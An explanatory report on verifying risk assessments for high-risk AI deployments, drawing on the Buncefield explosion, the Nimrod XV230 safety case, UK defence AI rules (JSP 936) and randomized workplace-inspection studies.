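# Independent oversight of AI risk assessment and mitigation in high-risk deployments

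## What does it mean to verify an AI risk assessment, and who can do it?

Independent oversight of AI risk means that someone outside an organisation checks whether it has worked out how its AI system could hurt people, and whether the safeguards it promised exist and work. This matters most where one error can kill, as in chemical plants, nuclear sites, aircraft, hospitals and armed forces, all of which now use AI. Most safety rules leave the initial risk assessment to the organisation. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells employers in *Steps needed to manage risk* that they can do the assessment themselves or appoint a competent person to help. People in heavy industry have long debated whether someone else should then have to check the assessment, but the debate is fairly new for AI.

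### The terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a reactor that can overheat. Risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity. *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk this way, and the European Union adopted almost the same definition in its AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. ISO/IEC define harm as injury, or damage to property or the environment, while the EU's list of "serious incidents" also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A high-risk deployment is therefore the use of an AI system where its failure could cause death, injury or serious loss of rights, though individual statutes define the boundary differently.

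A risk assessment is a record of what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what the organisation will do about it. Engineers also use the term for the process that produces the record, but the record is what an outsider can ask to see. A mitigation is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. Some mitigations deserve more trust than others. ISO/IEC put safer design first, guards and protective devices second and instructions to users last, because even well-designed protective devices fail or get bypassed and people may not follow instructions. For an AI system that advises on reactor temperature, safer design might mean a hard limit on what it can recommend, the protective device might be an automatic shutdown, and the instructions might be a paragraph in the manual.

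Residual risk is the risk left after mitigation. A checker can verify that it is about as small as the organisation claims and that it falls within a limit somebody has openly accepted. Because it is never zero, nobody can verify that a system is "safe" in the everyday sense.

Risk assessment and mitigation are usually shared between the developer, which builds the AI system (the AI Act calls it the "provider"), and the deployer, which uses the system in its own operations. Electropedia (2013), the international electrical vocabulary, has a note on residual risk that lists separately the risk remaining after the designer's measures and the risk remaining after the user's. The distinction matters because both parties can overlook a good deal of risk. For example, a developer may know exactly how its model behaves when a temperature reading drifts but have no idea how the customer has wired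 the plant.

### Four checks

"Verifying a risk assessment" can mean four different things, and an organisation can pass one while failing the next:

1. Does an assessment exist, for this system in this place?
2. Is it sound? Are the important hazards in it, are the numbers defensible, does the reasoning hold?
3. Are its mitigations in place, on the site and not just on the page?
4. Do they still work in use, months or years later?

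British employers already have duties similar to all four. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) requires any employer with five or more staff to record the significant findings, and every employer to put controls in place and review whether they are working. It also warns employers not to "rely purely on paperwork". A change of staff, process or equipment should prompt a fresh review. AI can also need a fresh review when nothing visible on the site has changed, because a model's assumptions can go out of date. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, call this model drift and want the risk assessment to be used to monitor it.

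The second check is the hardest and requires the most expertise from an outsider. In some industries, the organisation has to make it easier by writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The check is difficult even in a very small example.

### A shared sensor

Suppose a chemical plant adds an AI system that advises operators on reactor temperature. (The figures here are invented.) The plant's engineers expect the system to give dangerous advice once in 100 years. If it does, an automatic trip should shut the reactor down, but the trip fails 1 time in 50 when it is needed.

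Process engineers commonly handle such a case with layers of protection analysis, or LOPA. They take the yearly frequency of the event that starts the trouble and multiply it by the probability that each layer of protection fails when called on. Chambers, a specialist in the method, describes the purpose as finding how much risk reduction the plant needs to meet a target frequency. Here the sum is short:

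0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 accidents a year, or one in 5,000 years.

If the company's target is one accident in 1,000 years, the plant passes with plenty to spare.

But multiplying the two numbers is only legitimate if the two failures have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the AI system and the trip take their temperature from the same sensor. When the sensor sticks at a low reading, the AI system recommends more heat, and the trip, fed the same low reading, stays idle. Say that 10% of failures are of this sort and defeat both. In the other 90% the trip still fails 1 time in 50. The rate becomes:

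0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.00118 accidents a year, or about one in 850 years.

The plant now misses its target, and the true rate is nearly six times the one in the assessment. The sensor accounts for about 85% of the true rate, so the obvious remedy, a trip ten times as reliable, would lower it only to about one in 980 years. The original calculation would give one in 50,000. A second sensor would remove most of the problem and might cost far less.

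The second of the four checks should find this error, because it is an error of reasoning, but only if the checker asks where the trip gets its reading. The first check would miss it because the assessment exists. The third probably would too, since an inspector who goes to see whether the plant has a trip will find one, and would notice the shared sensor only by tracing the cables. A routine test under the fourth check feeds the trip a high temperature to see whether it shuts the reactor down, and the trip would pass. Operating records might eventually reveal the fault if someone compared the sensor with another instrument, but relying on them means waiting for a near miss.

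Real assessments have this weakness. After an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, British fuel companies sent HSE their LOPA studies of what would happen if a tank overfilled. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. It found that some studies handled dependencies between starting events and protection layers inconsistently. Some split an event into parts and assumed without good reason that the parts were independent, which can make the danger look unrealistically rare. Most of the studies contained data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain. Only one tested how much its result would change if an input changed. In the invented plant, if the shared failures are 30% instead of 10%, the accident comes once in about 320 years. One company had set its tolerable risk at 10⁻⁶ without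 stating which risk the figure referred to.

A competent reader can find a lot by reading the assessment alone. But Chambers and colleagues took the companies' descriptions at face value and had no other knowledge of the sites, and a reader in that position cannot find a shared sensor that the document leaves out. Putting a person between the AI system and the reactor does not help much either. Slides on the method from HSE's own laboratory (HSL, 2016) include the case of an operator who relies on the control system's sensor. An operator who approves the AI system's advice based on the same wrong reading is not an independent layer of protection.

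### When the safeguard is there and does not work

The third and fourth checks both failed at Buncefield. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate major-accident sites in England and Wales. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the depot was filling with petrol when, at 03:05, its gauge stuck. Three alarms, set at rising levels, all depended on that gauge, so none sounded.

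The tank also had a separate high-level switch, independent of the gauge, that should have closed the valves, but it was inoperable. The switch had a test lever, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position after each test. The manufacturer had not explained this to the firm that installed and maintained the switch, and the firm's staff seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. As a result, the periodic tests left the switch disabled. Over 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, probably in part because it happened early on a Sunday.

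An inspector with a checklist could have ticked "independent switch fitted". The people running the tank did not know that they lacked knowledge the manufacturer had. An AI developer and its customer can easily end up in the same position.

### Who can check

An organisation's own safety department has the most access to drawings, logs and staff, and it can easily return to check again. But it can compel only what its managers allow, and it works under the same pressures as everyone else on the site. The COMAH Competent Authority found that at the Buncefield fuel depot, throughput had risen, head office gave too little engineering support, and keeping the fuel moving had become the main concern.

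A third-party auditor is a private or non-profit body, separate from the organisation, that examines the organisation against a standard. It sees what its contract allows it to see. It can refuse to certify, which matters if an insurer or a law requires the certificate, but it cannot order the organisation to fix anything. Auditors had examined Buncefield's management systems, but the audits did not correct the deficient systems for filling tanks or the staff's failure to follow them properly. The authority concluded that an audit has to test whether people use a system in practice. That requires the third and fourth checks, and auditors can be tempted to stop at the first.

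A regulator is a public body with legal power to inspect, demand evidence and order changes. Its advantage is that it can force organisations to comply, and Falco and colleagues point out that regulators can fine them and even shut them down. But a regulator lacks time on site, and it also needs specialists. Even HSE's guide for offshore inspectors, *Inspection of loss of containment*, marks where an inspector may need further expert help. Legal power also does not guarantee that the regulator will find a fault. The Buncefield fuel depot was in the top tier of Britain's major-hazard regime when it blew up, and the authority later changed its approach in response to that and other incidents.

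Accident investigators come last but often learn the most, because they know from the failure where to look. Falco and colleagues describe investigation as combining witness testimony and forensic evidence with data from a recorder such as an aircraft's "black box". The Buncefield investigators took over four years, and could not publish some of the underlying causes until the criminal cases had ended. Investigators may also lack the power to act on their findings. After crashes involving Tesla's automated driving, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had to ask a different agency to set stricter guidelines. AI investigations faced a more basic obstacle when Falco and colleagues wrote in 2021, because there was no standard specification for a black box and no settled procedure for investigating.

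### Where the proposal for AI came from

The best-known early proposal was modeled on the NTSB. In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, published an opinion article calling for independent oversight of algorithms and suggesting a National Algorithms Safety Board. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* described the board as an independent third party that would review how programs work, investigate their failures and tell the public. In his lecture slides *Algorithmic Accountability*, Shneiderman (2017) distinguished three kinds of oversight: planning oversight, continuous monitoring (as by the US Federal Reserve) and retrospective analysis of failures (as by the NTSB). He also listed factors that would determine how effective such a body would be, including its independence and its power to issue subpoenas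 and enforce its recommendations.

In 2019, GeekWire reported, Shneiderman said the board might instead be a "SWAT team" of algorithm experts who join investigations run by other agencies. By 2020 the board was one possibility within a wider scheme. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) described an early form of this scheme, with technical practices to make systems reliable, management strategies to create a culture of safety, and independent oversight to earn trust. That October, *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) developed the scheme into fifteen recommendations, five each for the software team, the organisation and the industry. The team keeps audit trails and tests its system. The organisation's leaders commit to safety, and its staff report failures and near misses (measuring such a culture is a separate problem). Government regulation is only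 one of the five industry-level items, alongside accounting firms, insurers, civil society groups and professional bodies.

In 2021, Falco and colleagues proposed independent audits of highly automated systems. The group of twenty included a former NTSB chairman, NASA engineers, an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re, and Shneiderman. Auditors would check that a system's risks were assessed before use, that it kept an audit trail from which analysts could reconstruct failures, and that it followed the rules of each place and sector, much as accountants check company books. A national oversight board for each industry would rule on doubtful cases. Insurers, courts and government agencies would press for compliance; an insurer could, for instance, refuse to cover an unaudited system. The group preferred that governments begin with incentives while regulators learned more about the risks.

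It was only a design, and they acknowledged that it would need testing. To make audits consistent, they proposed turning laws and good practice into rules that a company either complies with or doesn't, which looks awkward for the second check in particular. Such rules suit questions like whether a log exists or whether a company has installed a trip. The invented chemical plant would satisfy both, and could also satisfy a rule that it must calculate its accident rate, unless whoever wrote the rules had thought to ask about the sensor.

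## Can a risk assessment be completed and still miss the danger?

A safety case is more demanding than most risk assessments because its author has to argue that the system is safe, and readers can challenge that argument. Britain made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The team responsible for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, finished one in 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died from a hazard listed in the safety case.

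### How a safety case is built

A safety case usually consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. In the Military Aviation Authority's guidance for British military aircraft, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the top claim is normally that the aircraft is safe to operate, and that its crews operate it safely, in a defined setting. Nobody can test a claim that broad, so a safety case divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence a reader can inspect.

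In a simplified branch for the Nimrod, the claim might have been that a fire in the bay beside the No. 7 fuel tank would not destroy the aircraft. The argument would have been that a detector would warn the crew and a suppression system would put the fire out. The evidence would have been the drawings and test records for both devices. Someone who asked to see the test records would soon have learned whether they supported the claim.

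Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose work the manual draws on, observed that authors often neglect the argument, collecting test reports and leaving the reader to guess what the reports prove. He also held that any argument for safety must specify the context of use, so it needs to be reviewed for a new task or environment.

The hazard log is the working record of the safety case. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, it shows how the team evaluated each hazard and what risk remains. It then records either a recommendation for more work or someone's acceptance of the risk as "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that reducing it further would cost far more than the benefit justified. The hazard stays open until the log contains one of these entries and any work is finished.

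Somebody also has to accept the safety case as a whole. Under today's rules, a named "duty holder" does this. The duty holder is a senior commander who is personally accountable for the risk to life and owns the safety case once the aircraft is in service. When the Nimrod's safety case was under way, a project team in the ministry was responsible for accepting it.

### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, fire broke out aboard the Nimrod aircraft XV230 over Helmand, Afghanistan, shortly after it had refuelled in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach. The ministry later appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

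The executive summary of the Haddon-Cave report, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire aboard Nimrod XV230 to three design decisions. In about 1969 the manufacturer ran a hot-air duct through the bay beside the fuel tank. Its successor company added an air-conditioning pack fed by the same ducting in about 1979, and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling could leave through a valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the fuselage and seep in again near the duct, which was at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave thought this overflow was the most likely source of the fuel. The Military Aviation Authority points out that, if he was right, no component failed.

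BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair with regard to the source of the fuel. Enemy forces made investigators cut short their work at the crash site, and the earlier Board of Inquiry had considered a leaking pipe or coupling as well as an overflow. But this uncertainty makes little difference to the safety case, because the fuel reached the same hot duct whether it leaked or overflowed.

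### Who wrote the safety case, and who checked it

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

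BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was both. The Review found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. BAE Systems (2009) said it had learnt from the mistakes in its safety review and had already made improvements.

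The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, and it signed off the company's reports without reading them carefully. The team then ruled on the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

QinetiQ never established what its role was. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and later approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. In June 2004 the Safety Management Offices Group (2004) issued guidance to the ministry's project teams on hiring independent safety auditors, but the Nimrod team never properly appointed one.

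Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, had helped to write it, and very few there knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

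Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. Everyone involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. He also concluded that airworthiness had suffered because the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

### The four checks, applied to the Nimrod

The Nimrod passed the first check, because the ministry had a safety case for the right aircraft and could have shown it to anyone who asked.

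The Nimrod safety case failed the second test, soundness, and some of its flaws were much easier to spot than others. The hazard log was the easiest, since a clerk with no engineering training could have counted the open entries. The leak rate needed slightly more thought. The safety case put the likelihood of a fuel coupling leak at once in a million flying hours, but the ministry's records showed 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006. If the figure was meant for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would take 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously all year. The overflow route was the hardest to find because it depended on where a valve sat in relation to the bay, but crews had already seen fuel escape from that valve and get back into the fuselage further aft.

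The third check is whether the mitigations are in place. The case stated that the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither. A ground engineer could have corrected this error in a minute if asked. The case also relied on insulation around the hot ducting, but parts of it had none. At the Buncefield fuel depot, by contrast, the safety switch was installed but disabled.

The fourth check, on whether safeguards still work in use, also failed. Some of the insulation that did exist was in poor condition. The authors wrote that the duct carried hot air only during engine start, but crews used it throughout the flight to run the air conditioning. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

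He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Such judgements are easier to make in hindsight, but this one is convincing because the authors had already written the hazard down and needed only to follow it up.

The false claim about fire suppression may have done more harm than no claim at all. The Military Aviation Authority notes that such a convincing safeguard could have discouraged people from thinking further about the fire. Haddon-Cave wrote that military safety cases in general had become positively dangerous because they lulled people into a false sense of security. They were long, outside consultants wrote them for compliance, and auditors checked the process but seldom the substance. He still wanted to keep them, and told a nuclear industry audience in 2017 that, properly used, they were invaluable for anticipating and reducing risk.

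### What the ministry changed

Haddon-Cave made recommendations in eight main areas, including safety cases, procurement and the regulation of airworthiness. The government agreed to many of them, some only in principle. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs that he would create a military aviation authority and change how the ministry managed airworthiness and dealt with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

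The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened on 1 April 2010 under an air marshal, a three-star officer. It writes the air safety rules for all three services, audits whether units follow them, and can order immediate action on an aircraft type. It also receives reports of accidents and near misses. Engineers responsible for airworthiness can contact it without going through their chain of command.

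The ministry did not follow Haddon-Cave's design exactly. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety, but the MAA's manual still uses the old name. He also wanted the regulator to own a single risk case for each aircraft, but under the manual the operating commander owns it. That seems better, because a regulator that owned the case would be checking its own work.

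### Did the new regulator make flying safer?

Haddon-Cave had asked for an outside audit of the MAA, and there have been two. The first was in 2012. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* went through his recommendations one by one and marked many as completed. The panel found that commanders understood who was responsible for risk to life and recognised the MAA's authority. It also found that the MAA had never been fully staffed, and that other work had kept its staff from making full use of the accident and near-miss reports. One duty holder was concerned about how long an audit report had taken to reach the unit it was about.

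The panel for the second audit, in November 2014, included people from HSE, the Civil Aviation Authority, the US Army and the French military airworthiness authority. According to the regulator's own leaders, in their summary in the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*, the panel found that the ministry had implemented the remaining recommendations and dealt with the risks raised in 2012.

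Both audits measured whether the ministry had followed Haddon-Cave's recommendations, not whether fewer people died. Accident figures could not have shown that so soon. The Nimrod fire was the deadliest single incident for British forces since the Falklands War in 1982, 24 years earlier. If a loss of that size happens once every 24 years on average, there was about an 83% chance of none between April 2010 and the second audit, even if the regulator changed nothing. Near misses are far more common and would provide more evidence, but in 2012 the MAA had not yet made full use of near-miss reports.

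The MAA itself provides better, though mixed, evidence on safety cases. According to its manual, it commissioned a study of them because its auditors had found that people in defence had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case. The study reported in October 2016, two years after the second audit. Too often, the case was a collection of evidence that was not connected to the claim. Haddon-Cave had criticised much the same weakness, but this time a regulator was looking for it and rewrote its guidance in response.

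### A regulator inside the ministry

One objection to the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) is that it belongs to the organisation it regulates, the Ministry of Defence, whereas the Civil Aviation Authority is separate from the airlines. The MAA concedes in its manual that the ministry normally both creates the risk and regulates it. It answers that different parts of the ministry do the two jobs, so whoever prepares a safety argument does not also declare it acceptable. Since 2015 the MAA has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which brought six defence safety regulators under one head.

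The objection is strongest on funding. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to have a ring-fenced budget, but the ministry agreed only in principle and made the MAA seek its funds through the normal planning process. The MAA External Audit Panel recorded that resources had arrived in stages and that the MAA had to prioritise its work. A savings drive like the one before the Nimrod fire could therefore weaken the regulator along with the people it regulates. Haddon-Cave also asked for a site entirely separate from the ministry's equipment organisation, but most of the MAA's staff work at Abbey Wood in Bristol, where that organisation has its headquarters.

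But Haddon-Cave himself recommended a regulator that reported to a senior official in the ministry. QinetiQ, a separate company, approved reports it had not read. Moving the MAA out of the ministry would probably protect its budget, but somebody would still have to read the safety cases and look inside the aircraft.

### What the ministry requires for AI

The Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, version 1.1, November 2024), which it undertook to review at least every two years. The document uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. A cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

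Every project must assess its ethical risks, including physical harm, at the start and again whenever a material change affects them. It must also analyse the hazards the AI introduces and include them in the wider system's safety case. Once the AI is in use, somebody must monitor its performance and whether it is still operating in the conditions it was tested for. If severe harm is occurring, the team must stop using the AI until the risk is under control. On paper, these requirements cover most of the four checks.

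Safety evidence is harder to assemble for an AI system than for an aircraft part. With conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. The ministry acknowledges that they often cannot do this with machine learning, because the system learns its behaviour from data. The safety argument then depends much more on testing, so the ministry requires teams to set aside verification data, which a separate team uses to test the model. Where the remaining uncertainty is too great, JSP 936 forbids using AI.

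A project's risk rating determines who must approve it. "Critical" projects go to the ministry's second most senior official or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. "Major" ones go to a defence-wide committee, and "moderate" and "minor" ones stay with the part of the ministry that runs the project. The rating should reflect the risk that remains if the mitigations "are in place and working as intended". This is a weakness because the rating determines how much scrutiny a project gets, but only that scrutiny would establish whether the mitigations exist and work. Rating the Nimrod's fire risk this way would have meant counting a suppression system that did not exist, and the better rating could have kept the decision at a lower level.

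People outside the project team do have duties. Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all had done so by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Teams must notify this officer of any medium- or high-risk project. The officer must ensure that suitable assurance is in place but need not examine the evidence personally. The organisation's board must also send the ministry's second most senior official a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. According to *AI and Defence*, by the lawyer Whittaker, a newer handbook for practitioners sets out what evidence teams need and when to refer a problem upwards, though the handbook's legal and ethical section was unfinished when he wrote.

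All these officials work for the ministry, and JSP 936 does not require anyone outside it to confirm that a project has complied. It says that large projects and those with significant ethical risk "should" have independent ethics assurance, so a team can comply without it. Outsiders would also struggle to judge the assessments, because the ministry's toolkit for ethical risk assessment is not available to the public, according to the resource page *JSP 936* on a website developed with the ministry's research laboratory.

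AI in a military aircraft gets an extra check because its hazards go into a safety case that the MAA regulates. JSP 936 also covers software that suggests courses of action to commanders, but the MAA regulates only aircraft and the ground systems vital to flying them safely.

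## Does inspection by the state reduce harm?

Fatal military air crashes are too rare to show whether the Military Aviation Authority has made flying safer. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, so the best evidence on state inspection, none of which concerns AI, comes from factories, warehouses and nursing homes, mostly in the United States.

The effect of an inspection is hard to isolate, even when there are plenty of injuries to count. David Levine, an economist at Berkeley, gave three reasons in written testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint, so inspection looks harmful because the workplaces they visit have more injuries than others. Injury rates also tend to drop after a sudden spike whether or not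 anyone visits, and inspection can appear to have caused the drop. Finally, inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller records, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. After the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

### The California study

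From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in a *Science* article, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had not been randomly inspected. They matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees when several qualified. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to record those differently.

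The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the controls (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%). Injury costs fell by 26% (95% interval 8% to 51%). The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The study also looked for job losses and found none. Employment grew 2.7% more at the inspected firms than at the controls (interval −0.5% to 5.8%), payroll 0.5% more (−2% to 3%) and sales 0.2% more (−8.4% to 8.8%). A large loss of jobs is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out a fall in sales of as much as 8%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, against 5.6% of the controls, a difference that chance could easily explain.

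An average effect can hide harm to some firms. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, compared plants that federal inspectors fined with similar plants that they inspected but did not fine. Fines above $100 per worker cut employment by about 1% and raised the probability of closure by 70%. After smaller fines, employment rose by about 5% and closures halved. Watson's explanation is that small fines tend to go with cheap repairs that managers should have made anyway, and large fines with hazards that are expensive to fix.

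The weak point of the California study is its control group. The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn but did not have the list it drew them from, so they built a comparison group themselves. Some of the controls may have been firms that Cal/OSHA selected but never visited, since inspectors had some discretion. For this reason, the US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence "moderate", although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. Levine's comparison with a clinical trial therefore slightly overstated the strength of the evidence.

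### The federal lottery

The same three researchers then found a programme that had kept its lists. Each year from 1999 to 2014, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could manage into software that selected that many at random. The researchers obtained the lists for 2001 to 2010, so they knew which workplaces had been selected and which had not.

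Workplaces randomly selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of selection and the next three, according to the analysis the team had committed to in advance. If inspection had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded much of the work and published the result, called it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

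The final paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), is more favourable. It estimates that an inspection prevented 9% of serious injuries, or 2.4 injuries over five years. Much of the difference comes from which workplaces were inspected. By the end of the fourth year after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces selected and 28% of those not selected. The lottery therefore changed whether an inspection took place at only about half of the sites, so comparing selected and unselected workplaces understates the effect of an inspection. That comparison, in the paper's appendix, shows a 3.5% fall in injuries, which is just statistically significant at the 5% level.

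The 9% estimate is reassuringly close to the California figure, but it depends on how the researchers adjusted for later visits. Arnold Ventures did not adjust for them and estimated the effect of a visit at 4%, or 0.8 injuries. Employers also reported the injury counts themselves. However, the fall in injuries was slightly larger when the researchers excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad records, so changes in reporting probably do not explain it.

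Workplaces just above OSHA's cutoff for getting onto the list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, though they were hardly more dangerous. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) used this gap to estimate that an inspection cut injuries by about 20% at workplaces near the cutoff. They also noted that a similar study using a single year of data had found no significant effect.

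Johnson and colleagues used the same cutoff to test whether the threat of an inspection is enough to reduce injuries. Apparently it was not, since workplaces that narrowly made the list but were never inspected had no fewer injuries than those just below the cutoff. But OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list, and the cutoff usually moved from year to year, so most managers could not have known that their chances of inspection had changed. A regulator that announces whom it may inspect could get a different result.

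Research from other countries mostly points the same way. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. In the two newest studies, one of which was the federal lottery, the reduction was 11%. Most of the twelve studies did not assign inspections at random, and their results differed so much that the average means little. The better evidence seems to support a reduction of around 10%.

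### Choosing where to look

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, so their choice of workplaces matters. Johnson and colleagues used the lottery data to estimate how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented if the workplaces had been chosen differently. According to their figures, as quoted in *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) on the economics blog Conversable Economist, visiting the workplaces with the most injuries over several past years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did. Using machine learning to choose the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and using it to choose those where a visit was predicted to prevent the most injuries would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

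OSHA could therefore have achieved most of the gain with a rule that anyone could understand. It had ranked workplaces on a single year's injury rate, which can be high by chance. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) still favours the algorithms, but concedes that a "black box" raises problems of transparency and fairness. The estimates come from past data, and OSHA would have to try the new rules to confirm them.

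All these methods rely on data about injuries that have already happened. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a University of Pennsylvania researcher warned that targeting by injury rate misses firms whose dangerous conditions "have not yet caused grave harm". For example, the disabled switch at the Buncefield fuel depot hurt nobody until the night the gauge stuck, so a ranking by injuries would not have led an inspector to it.

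### Disasters are too rare for a trial

It would be natural to repeat the lottery with chemical plants and count explosions. The difficulty is the number of plants it would take. Bosomprah (2013), in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, gives the standard formula for comparing two rates, which works for accidents as well as for malaria. If λ₀ is the yearly accident rate per site without inspection and λ₁ the rate with it, each group needs

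(1.96 + 0.842)² × (λ₀ + λ₁) / (λ₀ − λ₁)² ≈ 7.85 × (λ₀ + λ₁) / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

site-years, where a site-year is one site observed for one year. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

The table applies the formula to four cases. The injury rate is roughly that of the uninspected workplaces in the federal study, and the other rates are invented.

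| What the trial counts | Yearly rate per site without inspection | Reduction from inspection | Site-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 4.62 | 10% | about 320 |
| Near misses | 0.1 | 10% | about 15,000 |
| Disasters | 0.001 | 50% | about 47,000 |
| Disasters | 0.001 | 10% | about 1.5 million |

A country that inspected only a randomly chosen half of its 1,000 hazardous plants would need about 3,000 years to detect the 10% reduction in disasters, and about 2,800 disasters would occur in that time. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that accidents are independent, sites are alike and inspectors visit exactly the plants selected.

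The 10% fall in injuries may not apply to disasters. It could, if inspections make managers take safety more seriously in general. But if an inspector only gets a firm to put guards on its saws, the risk of a disaster caused by a stuck fuel gauge stays the same.

Inspecting such sites can still be worthwhile. Suppose a disaster costs $1 billion and a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of one each year. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so inspections costing $50,000 a year would pay for themselves if they cut the risk by 5%. A trial would need about 6 million site-years in each group to detect so small a reduction. Requiring trial evidence first would therefore rule out inspections even where they were well worth the money. Bad regulators would also be harder to expose, because nobody could use disaster counts to prove that their inspections were useless.

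### What regulators use instead

A trial could count near misses instead of disasters. If near misses are 100 times as common, the trial needs only a hundredth of the site-years. But if near misses fall, disasters may not fall at the same rate. The count also depends on people choosing to report near misses. If injury reports can double after a few fines, reports of events in which nobody was hurt are probably even less stable, and a rise could mean either more danger or more honest reporting.

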